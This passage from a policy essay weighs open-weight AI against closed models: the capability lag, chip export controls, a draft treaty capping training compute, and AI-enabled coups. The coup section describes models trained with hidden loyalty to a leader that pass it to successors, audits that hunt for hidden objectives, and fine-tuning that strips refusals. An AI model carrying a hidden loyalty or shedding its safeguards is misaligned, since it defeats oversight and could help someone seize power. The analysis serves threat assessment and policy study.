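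The difference between public and private tests is larger. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers do this more aggressively. The last row of the table comes from an analysis of 17 benchmarks, which measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. On average, this lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. K3 fits this pattern. According to scaling01, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on FrontierMath, a set of mostly private mathematics problems.

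Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other hosts, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. OpenAI has also had access to some FrontierMath problems. Private tests are probably still the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because benchmarks are an imperfect measure of that work.

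Researchers also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, and find that in each era open models caught up with the first leading closed model in about half the time it took in the era before. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), also finds that the lag shrank, from 9.8 months in December 2024 to 3.4 in June 2026.

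Epoch AI's average instead rose from three months to four, and the 17-benchmark analysis found that the lag had grown since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The findings disagree partly because they start from different dates. December 2024 was an unusually bad month for open models, and R1 arrived a few weeks later. Three eras are also very little evidence for a law of halving. The evidence better fits a lag that rises and falls with each release than one that steadily shrinks.

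### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every estimate so far compares open models with closed ones that outsiders can use. Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources who describe a widening gap between the power of AI and people's ability to control it. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more capable than anything either company had released. If so, open models lag further behind than any published estimate shows, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

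Past delays in releasing models give some idea of how much release dates understate the lag. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates that Mythos was about as capable as Fable 5, which Anthropic released 105 days later, on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 after another 175 days. If the February version of Mythos was already that capable, Ergo was 280 days behind Anthropic, or about nine months instead of six.

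Open developers also have unreleased models, so the correction should account for delays on both sides. Open developers' delays have recently been short, though. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

### The same lag can hide a larger gap

How far a lag in months puts open models behind in capability depends on how fast the frontier is improving. Epoch AI put the average gap in early 2026 at eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. With a four-month lag, that suggests the frontier gains two points a month. If AI-assisted research doubled that pace, the same lag would mean a 16-point gap.

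That division overstates the pace because it combines the actual gap in points with the generous estimate of the lag. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, eight points takes nearly seven months, which is close to the six-month lag under the stricter rule. A six-month lag therefore means a gap of about seven points now, and would mean 14 if the pace of progress doubled.

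Something similar may already have happened in the second half of 2026. Raschka's matches imply that the closed frontier stood at roughly 323 points in June and 337 at the start of September. It had reached 368 by early December, so it rose about twice as much in the last three months as in the three before. The first two figures are approximate, because a closed model may have scored somewhat higher than the open model that later matched it.

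On Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader in September, according to Mozilla. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models by December. Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. But they suggest that open models can stay about three months behind while the gap in capability grows.

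### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Distillation shortens the lag because followers can learn from a leading model's answers instead of discovering everything themselves. It also tends to keep them behind, since they can't distil a model until its owner lets outsiders use it. It is unclear how much distillation contributes. Scaling01 found that Chinese labs' scores had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, when large-scale distillation may have begun. But the pattern could also be due to luck, to developers training for the tests, or to catching up being easier than leading. If American labs stopped releasing their best models, Chinese developers would have nothing new to distil.

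Catching up can also be cheap. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and wrote that "every gain comes from post-training". This let Z.ai avoid the most expensive stage of training, but the approach may not work indefinitely. According to scaling01, several American labs are working on models with about 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of K3. If the next large gains need models of that size, followers will have to pay for much larger training runs.

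They will also need the chips. Since 19 November 2026, the US government has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been using overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips. Unnamed sources cited in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

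Less frequent releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose Moonshot were the only open developer, released a model every six months and was always three months behind on release day. The lag would grow from three months to nine before each new release, and average six. With a release every 12 months, it would grow to 15 months and average nine. In practice other developers would release some models in between, but the average lag would still grow if Chinese companies in general released models less often.

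The measured lag also depends on how willing open and closed developers are to release their models. Axios reported in August that some American labs were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese labs kept releasing theirs. Such delays make open models look closer to the frontier even though the models haven't improved. If open developers became equally cautious, or decided to sell their best models instead of publishing them, the lag would grow.

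### Forecasts and how they fared

Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that when Moonshot announced K3 in July, analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". On Epoch AI's index, K3 immediately cut the open models' gap with Fable 5 from about ten points to five. The gain did not last, at least on the Intelligence Index. Scaling01 had predicted this in July, arguing that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models and that talk of catching up would end once they released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.

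Guesses about K3 itself were reasonably good. Before Epoch AI had a full set of results, scaling01 guessed 156–157 points, the blog's readers expected 158–159, and a calculation from the first few benchmarks gave 155.5. Epoch AI later put the figure at 157.3. But at 1.2 points a month, an error of two points shifts the estimated lag by more than six weeks, so claims that one new model has shortened the lag by a month deserve little weight until more test results are in.

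Scaling01 also forecast when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. The trend for Chinese models as a group gave 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. Moonshot's own trend gave 23 December 2026. Open models have done slightly better than these forecasts implied on some other measures. GLM-5.3 could already build complete cyberattacks in September, as Mythos could, and K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index in November. These measures differ from Epoch's index, but both results suggest that the March date was too late.

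A second forecast, based on the Intelligence Index, was that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and Chinese models would overtake American ones later that year. Scaling01 distrusted the index and did not endorse the result. K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind in December, so the February date now looks very unlikely.

### What a short or long lag does to power

A short lag limits what a closed lab can do with its lead. Customers are less likely to accept a high price or an unwelcome rule if they can expect an open model of the same quality in three months. A short lag also gives defenders little time to prepare for a dangerous capability before everyone has it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI made this point when it found that the cyber lag had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7. A long lag lets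 defenders with early access fix more flaws, but it also lets the model's owner charge more and take longer to decide who else may use it.

Faster progress would make this trade-off worse both for people who worry about monopoly and for people who worry about misuse. Defence depends on how long the lag lasts, since a hospital may need a year to replace its old software however quickly AI improves. Competition depends more on the gap in capability, since customers pay for better work. If the pace of progress doubled and the lag stayed at six months, defenders would have the same six months to prepare for a jump twice as large, and the open models customers could switch to would be twice as far behind in capability.

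For work that needs only a fixed level of ability, the lag soon stops mattering. Mozilla estimates that both open and closed models can do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that only closed ones can do tasks of eight to 12 hours. The upper limit comes from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and both kinds of model have improved since. But wherever the limits now are, a customer whose tasks are all within open models' reach gains little from a closed model's greater ability. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple.

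In a contest, such as defending a network against an attacker with a stronger model, a model's usefulness depends on how it compares with the opponent's. The same is true in war, or when a faction plans a coup with a model nobody else has. AI research may be the most important contest, because a lab whose model speeds up its own research also gets its next model sooner. If the leader's pace doubled to 2.4 points a month while open developers stayed at 1.2, a gap of seven points would grow to about 21 within a year. Followers might prevent this by using open models in their own research or by copying the leader's methods, but they would have less to copy if the leader published neither its methods nor its models.

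A lab can also use its best model for research without selling it, so the published lag is a poor guide to this contest. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models for internal use, open models would appear to catch up with the closed models on sale and prices would probably fall, but the two companies' private lead could still grow.

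## Coups, dissidents and authoritarian states

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a few people, or even one, could use very advanced AI to seize power over a country, including an established democracy. A lab that keeps its best model to itself could use it this way. Open weights might prevent this by giving other people similar models. But in a country that is already authoritarian, the police can download the same models as the government's opponents.

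### How AI could replace a plotter's accomplices

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a tenth of an army can prevail over the rest. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, which can work if nobody contradicts them. A head of state can also take power gradually by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example of this is Venezuela.

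After a coup, the new rulers still need people to run the country. Davidson describes a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers would remove this check.

Forethought describes three ways this could happen, all of which require AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design:

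- **Loyalty to a leader.** The army buys robots that replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the leader, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.
- **Hidden loyalty.** The head of an AI company tells the company's AI workers to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the army deploys one of them.
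- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials have much stronger AI than everyone else, and use it to hack military systems, build weapons or outmanoeuvre their opponents.

These risks can also reinforce each other. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best model could give an AI system a hidden loyalty that nobody else has the tools to find.

All this is a rough forecast. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he calls "very made up". He still considers coups a more important risk than AI-assisted bioterrorism, though he has not compared them in depth. He argues that many people want more power and some of them will control advanced AI by default, while very few people want to kill everyone. If he is right, a policy that reduces bioterrorism by concentrating control of AI could do more harm than good.

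### Exclusive access and the length of a coup

Open weights are most useful against exclusive access to AI, provided that open models follow closed ones quickly. How quickly they need to follow depends on the kind of coup. Open models took roughly eight or nine months to match the general ability apparently available to Anthropic's staff in February 2026. A leader who dismantled a democracy over several years would face opponents whose models kept catching up, but someone who hacked an army's drones could seize power within days, before an open model caught up. Forethought also expects AI to speed up its own development, and a delay of a few months could then leave everyone else far behind.

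Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a real but mild example of exclusive access. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that Anthropic appears to have behaved responsibly, but objects that one company decided which infrastructure to protect and whom to trust with a dangerous model, without any agreed criteria. Within six months, GLM-5.3 ended part of that exclusivity by giving everyone, including criminals, comparable hacking ability, though Anthropic had released stronger models by then.

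### What inspection can find

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders look for a hidden loyalty. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment in which teams of auditors searched a model for a hidden objective. The team that could only ask the model questions failed, while all the teams that had its training data succeeded. Someone inspecting Kimi K3 would have more access than the first team, because the weights are public, but would lack the training data that helped the others. A fully open model such as K2-Horizon is much better suited to this kind of audit.

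Publishing a model's weights also creates a lasting risk that a hidden loyalty will be exposed. Davidson imagines a company that trains a secretly loyal model, and someone who discovers a new test five years later and runs it on a stored copy. A company can delete a closed model, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. If outsiders had a one-in-five chance of finding the loyalty each year, they would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding it within five years. That might deter a patient plotter, but not one who expected to be in power within a year.

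An executive plotting a coup could publish a clean model and put a hidden loyalty only in the version sold to the army. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training and checking later that it has not changed. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of an open model, but only someone with access to the army's computers can check whether they are running that model. Fine-tuning the model for legitimate military work would also change the fingerprint.

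Having several independent developers may protect against coups more than openness does. Davidson points out that two labs could audit each other's models, and that an army could let one lab's system control a robot and the other's shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both. These checks would work with closed models, although open ones would make it easier for a country without its own AI lab to find a second system. But if every supplier built on the same open model, a loyalty hidden in it could end up in all their products.

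### Obedient AI in the hands of a leader

Open weights do little to stop a coup by a leader who controls the army's robots. Opponents with a copy of K3 could ask it for legal or strategic advice, but they couldn't install it on the government's robots. Davidson also thinks a leader would not need better AI than everyone else for this kind of coup, because the plan is obvious once enough robots obey him.

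Open weights could make a coup easier. Forethought wants developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups, and wants contracts to limit how governments may use the models. A leader with an open model could fine-tune the refusals away and would need no contract with its developer. The leader would still need engineers to do this, but not the cooperation of a company whose staff might object or warn the public.

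A closed supplier cannot be relied on to resist its own government. Davidson expects AI companies to be in a weak position if the executive demands models without safeguards, and the order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos in June 2026 showed how quickly the US government can make a company comply. So a determined American president could probably get obedient AI with or without open weights. Open weights would make more difference in a country with no AI lab of its own, where a foreign supplier might refuse.

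The better protections concern how an army uses AI. Forethought recommends that no single person command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. An army could ensure this by passing orders through several officers or by requiring several people to approve large operations. Forethought also suggests a hard-coded, human-controlled off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. An army could adopt these measures with either open or closed models.

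### Sharing with overseers instead of everyone

Forethought would rather share dangerous capabilities with several overseers than with the whole public. It considers a single actor with exclusive access the worst arrangement, because it creates a very high risk of a coup. Sharing with auditors, government testing institutes and politicians from different parties greatly reduces that risk without giving the capability to terrorists. How widely to share depends on the capability:

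| Capability | Who should have it, according to Forethought |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems, then others once those systems are safer |
| AI research | The developer's employees, outside auditors and testing institutes |
| Strategy and general office work | The public, where possible |

Developers who release open weights can't follow this table, because one file contains all of a model's abilities. GLM-5.3 can help an opposition party plan a campaign, but anyone who downloads it for that purpose also gets a model that can build cyberattacks. The owner of a closed model can let it answer questions about strategy and block those about hacking. Dario Amodei mentions research on training models in separable modules, which might eventually let developers publish some abilities without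 others.

Sharing with overseers has its own weakness. In Davidson's account of gradual coups, the leader first takes over the courts and legislatures that would oversee the AI. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but it thinks that some would be hard for a leader to remove alone and that many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose.

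Part of the solution may be to give overseers, such as legislatures, copies of the weights and computers to run them on. A company or a president could close a legislature's account with an AI service overnight, but would have to seize the legislature's own machines to stop it from using a model that runs on them. This would keep the main advantage of open weights, that nobody can easily withdraw them, without giving the model to everyone. It would also create more places from which someone could steal the weights.

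### The case for spreading AI widely

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues more broadly for dispersing power in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without making them depend on a central authority. Buterin's examples include secure software, cheap air testers that detect viruses, and vaccine instructions that any modern medical facility could follow.

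Buterin thinks decentralized societies do best where defence is easy, because people then don't need a strong ruler to protect them. Where attack is easier, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then staying in charge permanently. On this view, spreading AI without improving defences won't keep power dispersed for long. But centralizing AI for safety is also dangerous, because the centre may become the threat. His argument therefore supports open weights only alongside a serious effort on defence, and he thought the most powerful models would probably be closed anyway.

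In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies invest in people largely because they need their labor, and that AI which replaces workers will weaken this incentive. They propose spreading AI that makes people more productive, so that people stay economically necessary for longer and more of them own part of the new economy. They cite the personal computer as a precedent, arguing that without it, computing would have continued to strengthen large companies and bureaucracies.

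Open models would contribute in two ways. Small firms could fine-tune them with their own knowledge instead of handing it to a big lab, and competition would push prices down. Drago and Laine worry about a period when an AI system that does a skilled job costs about $20,000 a year, cheap enough for a company to replace an employee but too expensive for most individuals. Open models would help shorten this period. But cheap models also make it easier to replace workers, so open weights serve this plan only if people build tools that need a human. Drago and Laine want developers to favour such tools, but open weights don't ensure that they will.

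Drago and Laine also insist on preventing disasters first. They expect that an attack clearly carried out with AI would lead governments to centralize control of the technology, perhaps permanently. The misuse of an open model could therefore cause the concentration of power that open models are supposed to prevent. Scott Alexander expects much the same reaction but is willing to wait for it, whereas Drago and Laine want governments to fund defences such as DNA screening on the scale of Operation Warp Speed.

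The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh lives lost to misuse against these larger risks in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025). He guessed that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. He thought they would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would account for only 30,000 deaths a year, so his total depends on a larger increase or on deadlier pandemics.

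Even so, Greenblatt thought such releases would probably do more good than harm. They would help outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and would make the public more aware of what AI can do, which he thought would also reduce the risk of a coup. His main concern was AI taking over. He would not campaign for the releases because their benefits were so uncertain, and he expected open weights to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half. The public awareness argument is weak, though, since people can also learn what AI can do from closed models available to them.

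### Whether compute decides the contest

One objection to all these arguments for diffusion is that equal access to a model does not mean equal power. Forethought warns that even if everyone had the same model, a few people who controlled most of the computing power could still have a dangerous advantage. An opposition party might be able to buy the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for K3, but the owner of a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could run more than 8,000 installations of that size. The owner could also train a better model. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander notes that people with open weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a frontier lab can.

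Drago and Laine consider a version of this objection, that richer rivals could always buy stronger AI. They reply that the advantage this gives depends on how much extra intelligence helps. It can help a great deal in a race, such as trading on financial markets or trying to make a discovery first. It helps less when success depends on having a particular piece of information or on a slow physical process.

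The same distinction applies to seizing power. A journalist checking whether a decree breaks the constitution needs one good answer, which stays correct even if the government can run the same model thousands of times. But someone searching thousands of military systems for weaknesses, or designing a new generation of drones, benefits from every extra copy of the model they can run. Open weights are therefore a better defence against propaganda and legal manipulation than against a sudden seizure of military power. Drago and Laine hope every home will eventually have an AI chip, but accept that such chips are still very expensive.

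### What authoritarian governments gain

Davidson thinks China and Russia are at especially high risk of a leader using AI to make his power permanent, because their leaders already face few checks. He admits he sometimes finds it hopeless to look for a way to prevent this.

The best-known example of an authoritarian state adapting an open model is the reported use of Meta's Llama by Chinese military researchers in 2024. At the time, it was an argument against American companies publishing weights. That argument is now mostly outdated because China has since produced the strongest open models itself. Its army has little need of American models, and stopping their release would hinder it very little.

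In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei imagines China training a model in secret, with the army using it in drones and the Ministry of State Security using it for surveillance and repression. This possibility counts against the hope that openness will keep governments in check, since Chinese citizens can't download or inspect a model that the army keeps to itself. Outsiders can infer from published Chinese models only the minimum capability that the army is likely to have.

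Open weights matter more to authoritarian governments that can't build good models. Much surveillance, such as sorting messages by topic or flagging criticism of the president, needs only a fixed level of ability. If ten million people each wrote 1,000 tokens a day, a model would have to process ten billion tokens a day. At $0.13 per million tokens, the average price that American companies paid for open models in 2026, that would cost $1,300 a day, or less than half a million dollars a year. At the average price of closed models, $0.70, it would cost about $2.6 million a year, which most governments could also afford. The main advantage of an open model here is that no foreign company can see what the police are doing or refuse to serve them. A state that uses a closed model risks exposure, as happened to the Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used Claude.

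Without open weights, a smaller authoritarian government would have to rely on foreign suppliers. Davidson suggests that American companies could refuse to sell to such governments, or sell them only models that won't help a leader remove checks on his power. But he thinks that surveillance consists of many narrow tasks that look harmless one at a time, and that China will eventually sell powerful AI to any autocracy that wants it. He therefore regards such restrictions as a way to gain time. Drago and Laine also favour limiting the AI available to totalitarian states, which is hard to reconcile with their support for open weights, since a developer who publishes a model's weights can't keep those states from obtaining them.

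### What dissidents gain

For a dissident or a journalist, the greatest advantage of an open model is privacy. A model on a laptop can translate a leaked document or summarize hundreds of pages of court records without sending anything to a company that might store it or be forced by a government to hand it over. It also works when the authorities shut down the internet. A small model fits on a memory stick, so people can pass it around. Models this small are far behind frontier models, but they are good enough for most of these tasks.

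These benefits depend on running the model locally. Someone who uses K3 through a hosting company still has to trust that company, and few activists can afford the hardware to run it themselves. A local model also can't look up today's news during an internet shutdown, get a message past a censor or protect a laptop from a police search. If its developer trained it to avoid forbidden subjects, it may mislead the activists who rely on it. The enthusiasm of hobbyists on forums such as r/LocalLLaMA is weak evidence of how useful local models are to people at risk of arrest.

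Without open weights, dissidents would lose one of the few AI tools they can use without anyone's permission. They would have to use closed services, if these were available in their country and safe to reach. Those services might offer better models, but they would stop working during an internet shutdown, and a provider could suspend an account or comply with a government's demand for its records. A large state like China would lose much less, because it could train its own models or order a domestic company to supply one, but the police in a smaller dictatorship would lose a tool that no supplier can monitor.

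## Open weights and global limits on AI

Some researchers want governments to limit how powerful AI becomes, whoever controls it. A global limit would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and inspectors would check compliance. Governments can enforce such a limit by shutting down a data centre before it finishes training a model, but enforcement is harder once the weights are public because they cannot recall downloaded copies.

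No such limit exists yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty is meant to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher and colleagues think there is a serious risk that such AI would kill everyone.

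### How the draft treaty would work

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The treaty would measure training in operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
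| Any other training above 10²² operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve |
| Training below 10²² operations | Unrestricted |

DeepSeek-V3, an open model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the cap for new models.

Every country in the coalition would have 120 days to register any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a facility open to inspection. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. If members suspected a secret site, and the United States and China both agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres.

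Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. Unregistered groups of chips this small seem safe to ignore only if methods stop improving, so the draft also bans research into more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the cap would fail without the ban.

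### What the treaty would do about published weights

None of the draft's 15 articles bans publishing weights, but the draft would make it illegal to train a stronger general-purpose model, so there would be few new dangerous weights to publish. Existing models are harder to deal with. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these models, and set a lower cap on further training so that people can't improve the models much.

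The chip rules would affect users of the largest open models anyway. An unregistered group of chips could have at most 1.28 terabytes of memory, and Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. A ministry that wanted to run the full model at a useful speed would have to put its machines in a registered facility. But a version compressed to two bits per weight would take up only 0.7 terabytes, so people could still run a somewhat worse K3 on unregistered chips.

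The cap on further training is also easier to evade than the cap on new models. Sixteen H100s could exceed it in about ten weeks. Many dangerous changes to a model need far less computing than the cap allows. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses. If a model uses 50 billion weights for each token, fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the level at which monitoring begins. Removing a model's safeguards usually takes even less, so the treaty would do little to prevent it.

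Enforcing limits on an open model would also require reaching everyone who has a copy. To restrict Claude Fable 5, the US government sent an order to one company. But, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, anyone with a copy of an open model can combine it with other models, connect it to software tools and republish the result, all without the developer's knowledge.

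The draft therefore works only if the models already in circulation are not catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone has already trained such a model, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive. They thought the models of August 2025 were still weak enough that governments could avoid this. GLM-5.3, which is much more dangerous, came out about a year later. It has not caused a catastrophe, but each stronger release raises the level of danger that a later treaty would have to accept.

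### What a limit could still achieve

Published weights don't make it easier to hide the training of a frontier model. An H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the power lines, the waste heat, and cooling units like those Epoch AI counted at Huawei's Horinger site. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

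Existing weights also set a minimum for what people can do with AI. A treaty could still prevent much more dangerous models, because a stored copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro does not get better by itself. The minimum can rise somewhat as people find better prompts and tools for old models, and further training can add a great deal, as it did for GLM-5.3. Whether the draft's cap would have prevented GLM-5.3's gains depends on how much computing power Z.ai used for that training.

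Another option is to restrict only the most capable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep the weights of its top tier private and preserve the benefits of open release for the two tiers below. Özcan and colleagues would similarly let developers publish more as they demonstrate that a model is safe. Most users of open models would notice little difference, since models with fewer than a billion parameters account for most downloads. But a developer can measure a model's capability only after training it, and by then someone could leak or steal the weights. Scher and colleagues use the amount of computing instead of capability because inspectors can measure it in advance, although it is a cruder guide to danger.

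A limit on new training therefore looks technically feasible even with many open models in circulation. Limiting how people use the models they already have is much harder, as American officials found when they considered restricting Chinese models.

### American proposals to restrict Chinese models

K3's release revived an argument inside the Trump administration. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that officials considered several restrictions in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked them all. By July 2026, some of those colleagues had left. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

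| Measure | Intended effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Putting developers on the Entity List | Americans need a licence to export to them | The rule covers exports to a developer, while a download goes the other way |
| Liability for hosts | American hosts must guarantee that Chinese models are secure and pay for breaches | Users can run the weights themselves or use a foreign host |
| Procurement ban | Government systems can't use the models | Other organizations still can |
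| Security advisory | Companies avoid the models voluntarily | It has no legal force |

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, provides a partial test of the Entity List. It was already listed when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, and it later published GLM-5.3. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls it a "puzzling idea" to use export controls to restrict what American companies import. A listing might still deter large companies, especially big hosts, which K3's licence already obliges to deal with Moonshot. It would be much less likely to deter someone who downloads the weights anonymously.

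The Commerce Department has a stronger power over foreign information technology, which it used to ban the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and to restrict Chinese technology in internet-connected cars in 2025. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that the department could use the same power to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending data to Chinese AI services. The article favours eventual restrictions but argues that a rushed ban "is bound to fail", because it could not recall downloaded weights and would look arbitrary without published evidence. It recommends that the government test Chinese models publicly and turn the results into standards for cloud companies and government buyers. Restrictions based on those standards would be more likely to survive a court challenge.

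*Regulate, Don't Ban* would instead require Chinese and American models to pass the same safety tests. It also objects to using national security powers to punish alleged distillation. An American company that believes Moonshot stole its intellectual property can file a complaint with the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. The Constitution may impose another constraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

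Uren opposes a ban because American companies would lose cheap models that have proved useful in cyber defence. Brookings adds that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. Uren also expected Beijing to start restricting releases for its own reasons, and in October it drafted export controls on some AI technologies.

By early December 2026, Washington had acted mainly on chips. In June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). In November, the Commerce Department adopted its rule on chips in foreign data centres. It then added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List. The department cited a significant risk that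 they would divert advanced chips but did not say that any had done so (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

None of the July proposals had become a general ban on Chinese weights, and American companies' use of open models had risen sharply since the summer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are a much better chokepoint than weights because nobody can copy a chip by downloading it. Chip controls can delay Moonshot's next model, but they do nothing about its existing model, K3. A ban on hosting would have cut commercial use substantially, because most companies rent open models instead of running them themselves. But attackers would have ignored it, so it would have done more to protect American AI companies from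 competition than to protect the public from attacks.

### Calls to slow down or stop

On 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

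The request doesn't mention open weights, but it would be hard to carry out without the companies that publish them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the signatories' problem as one in which any lab would lose too much by slowing down alone. If the closed labs stopped improving their models while open developers continued at 1.2 points a month on Epoch AI's index, a gap of seven points would close in about six months. Scher and colleagues likewise estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A slowdown would need Moonshot and Z.ai to take part, and therefore probably the Chinese government.

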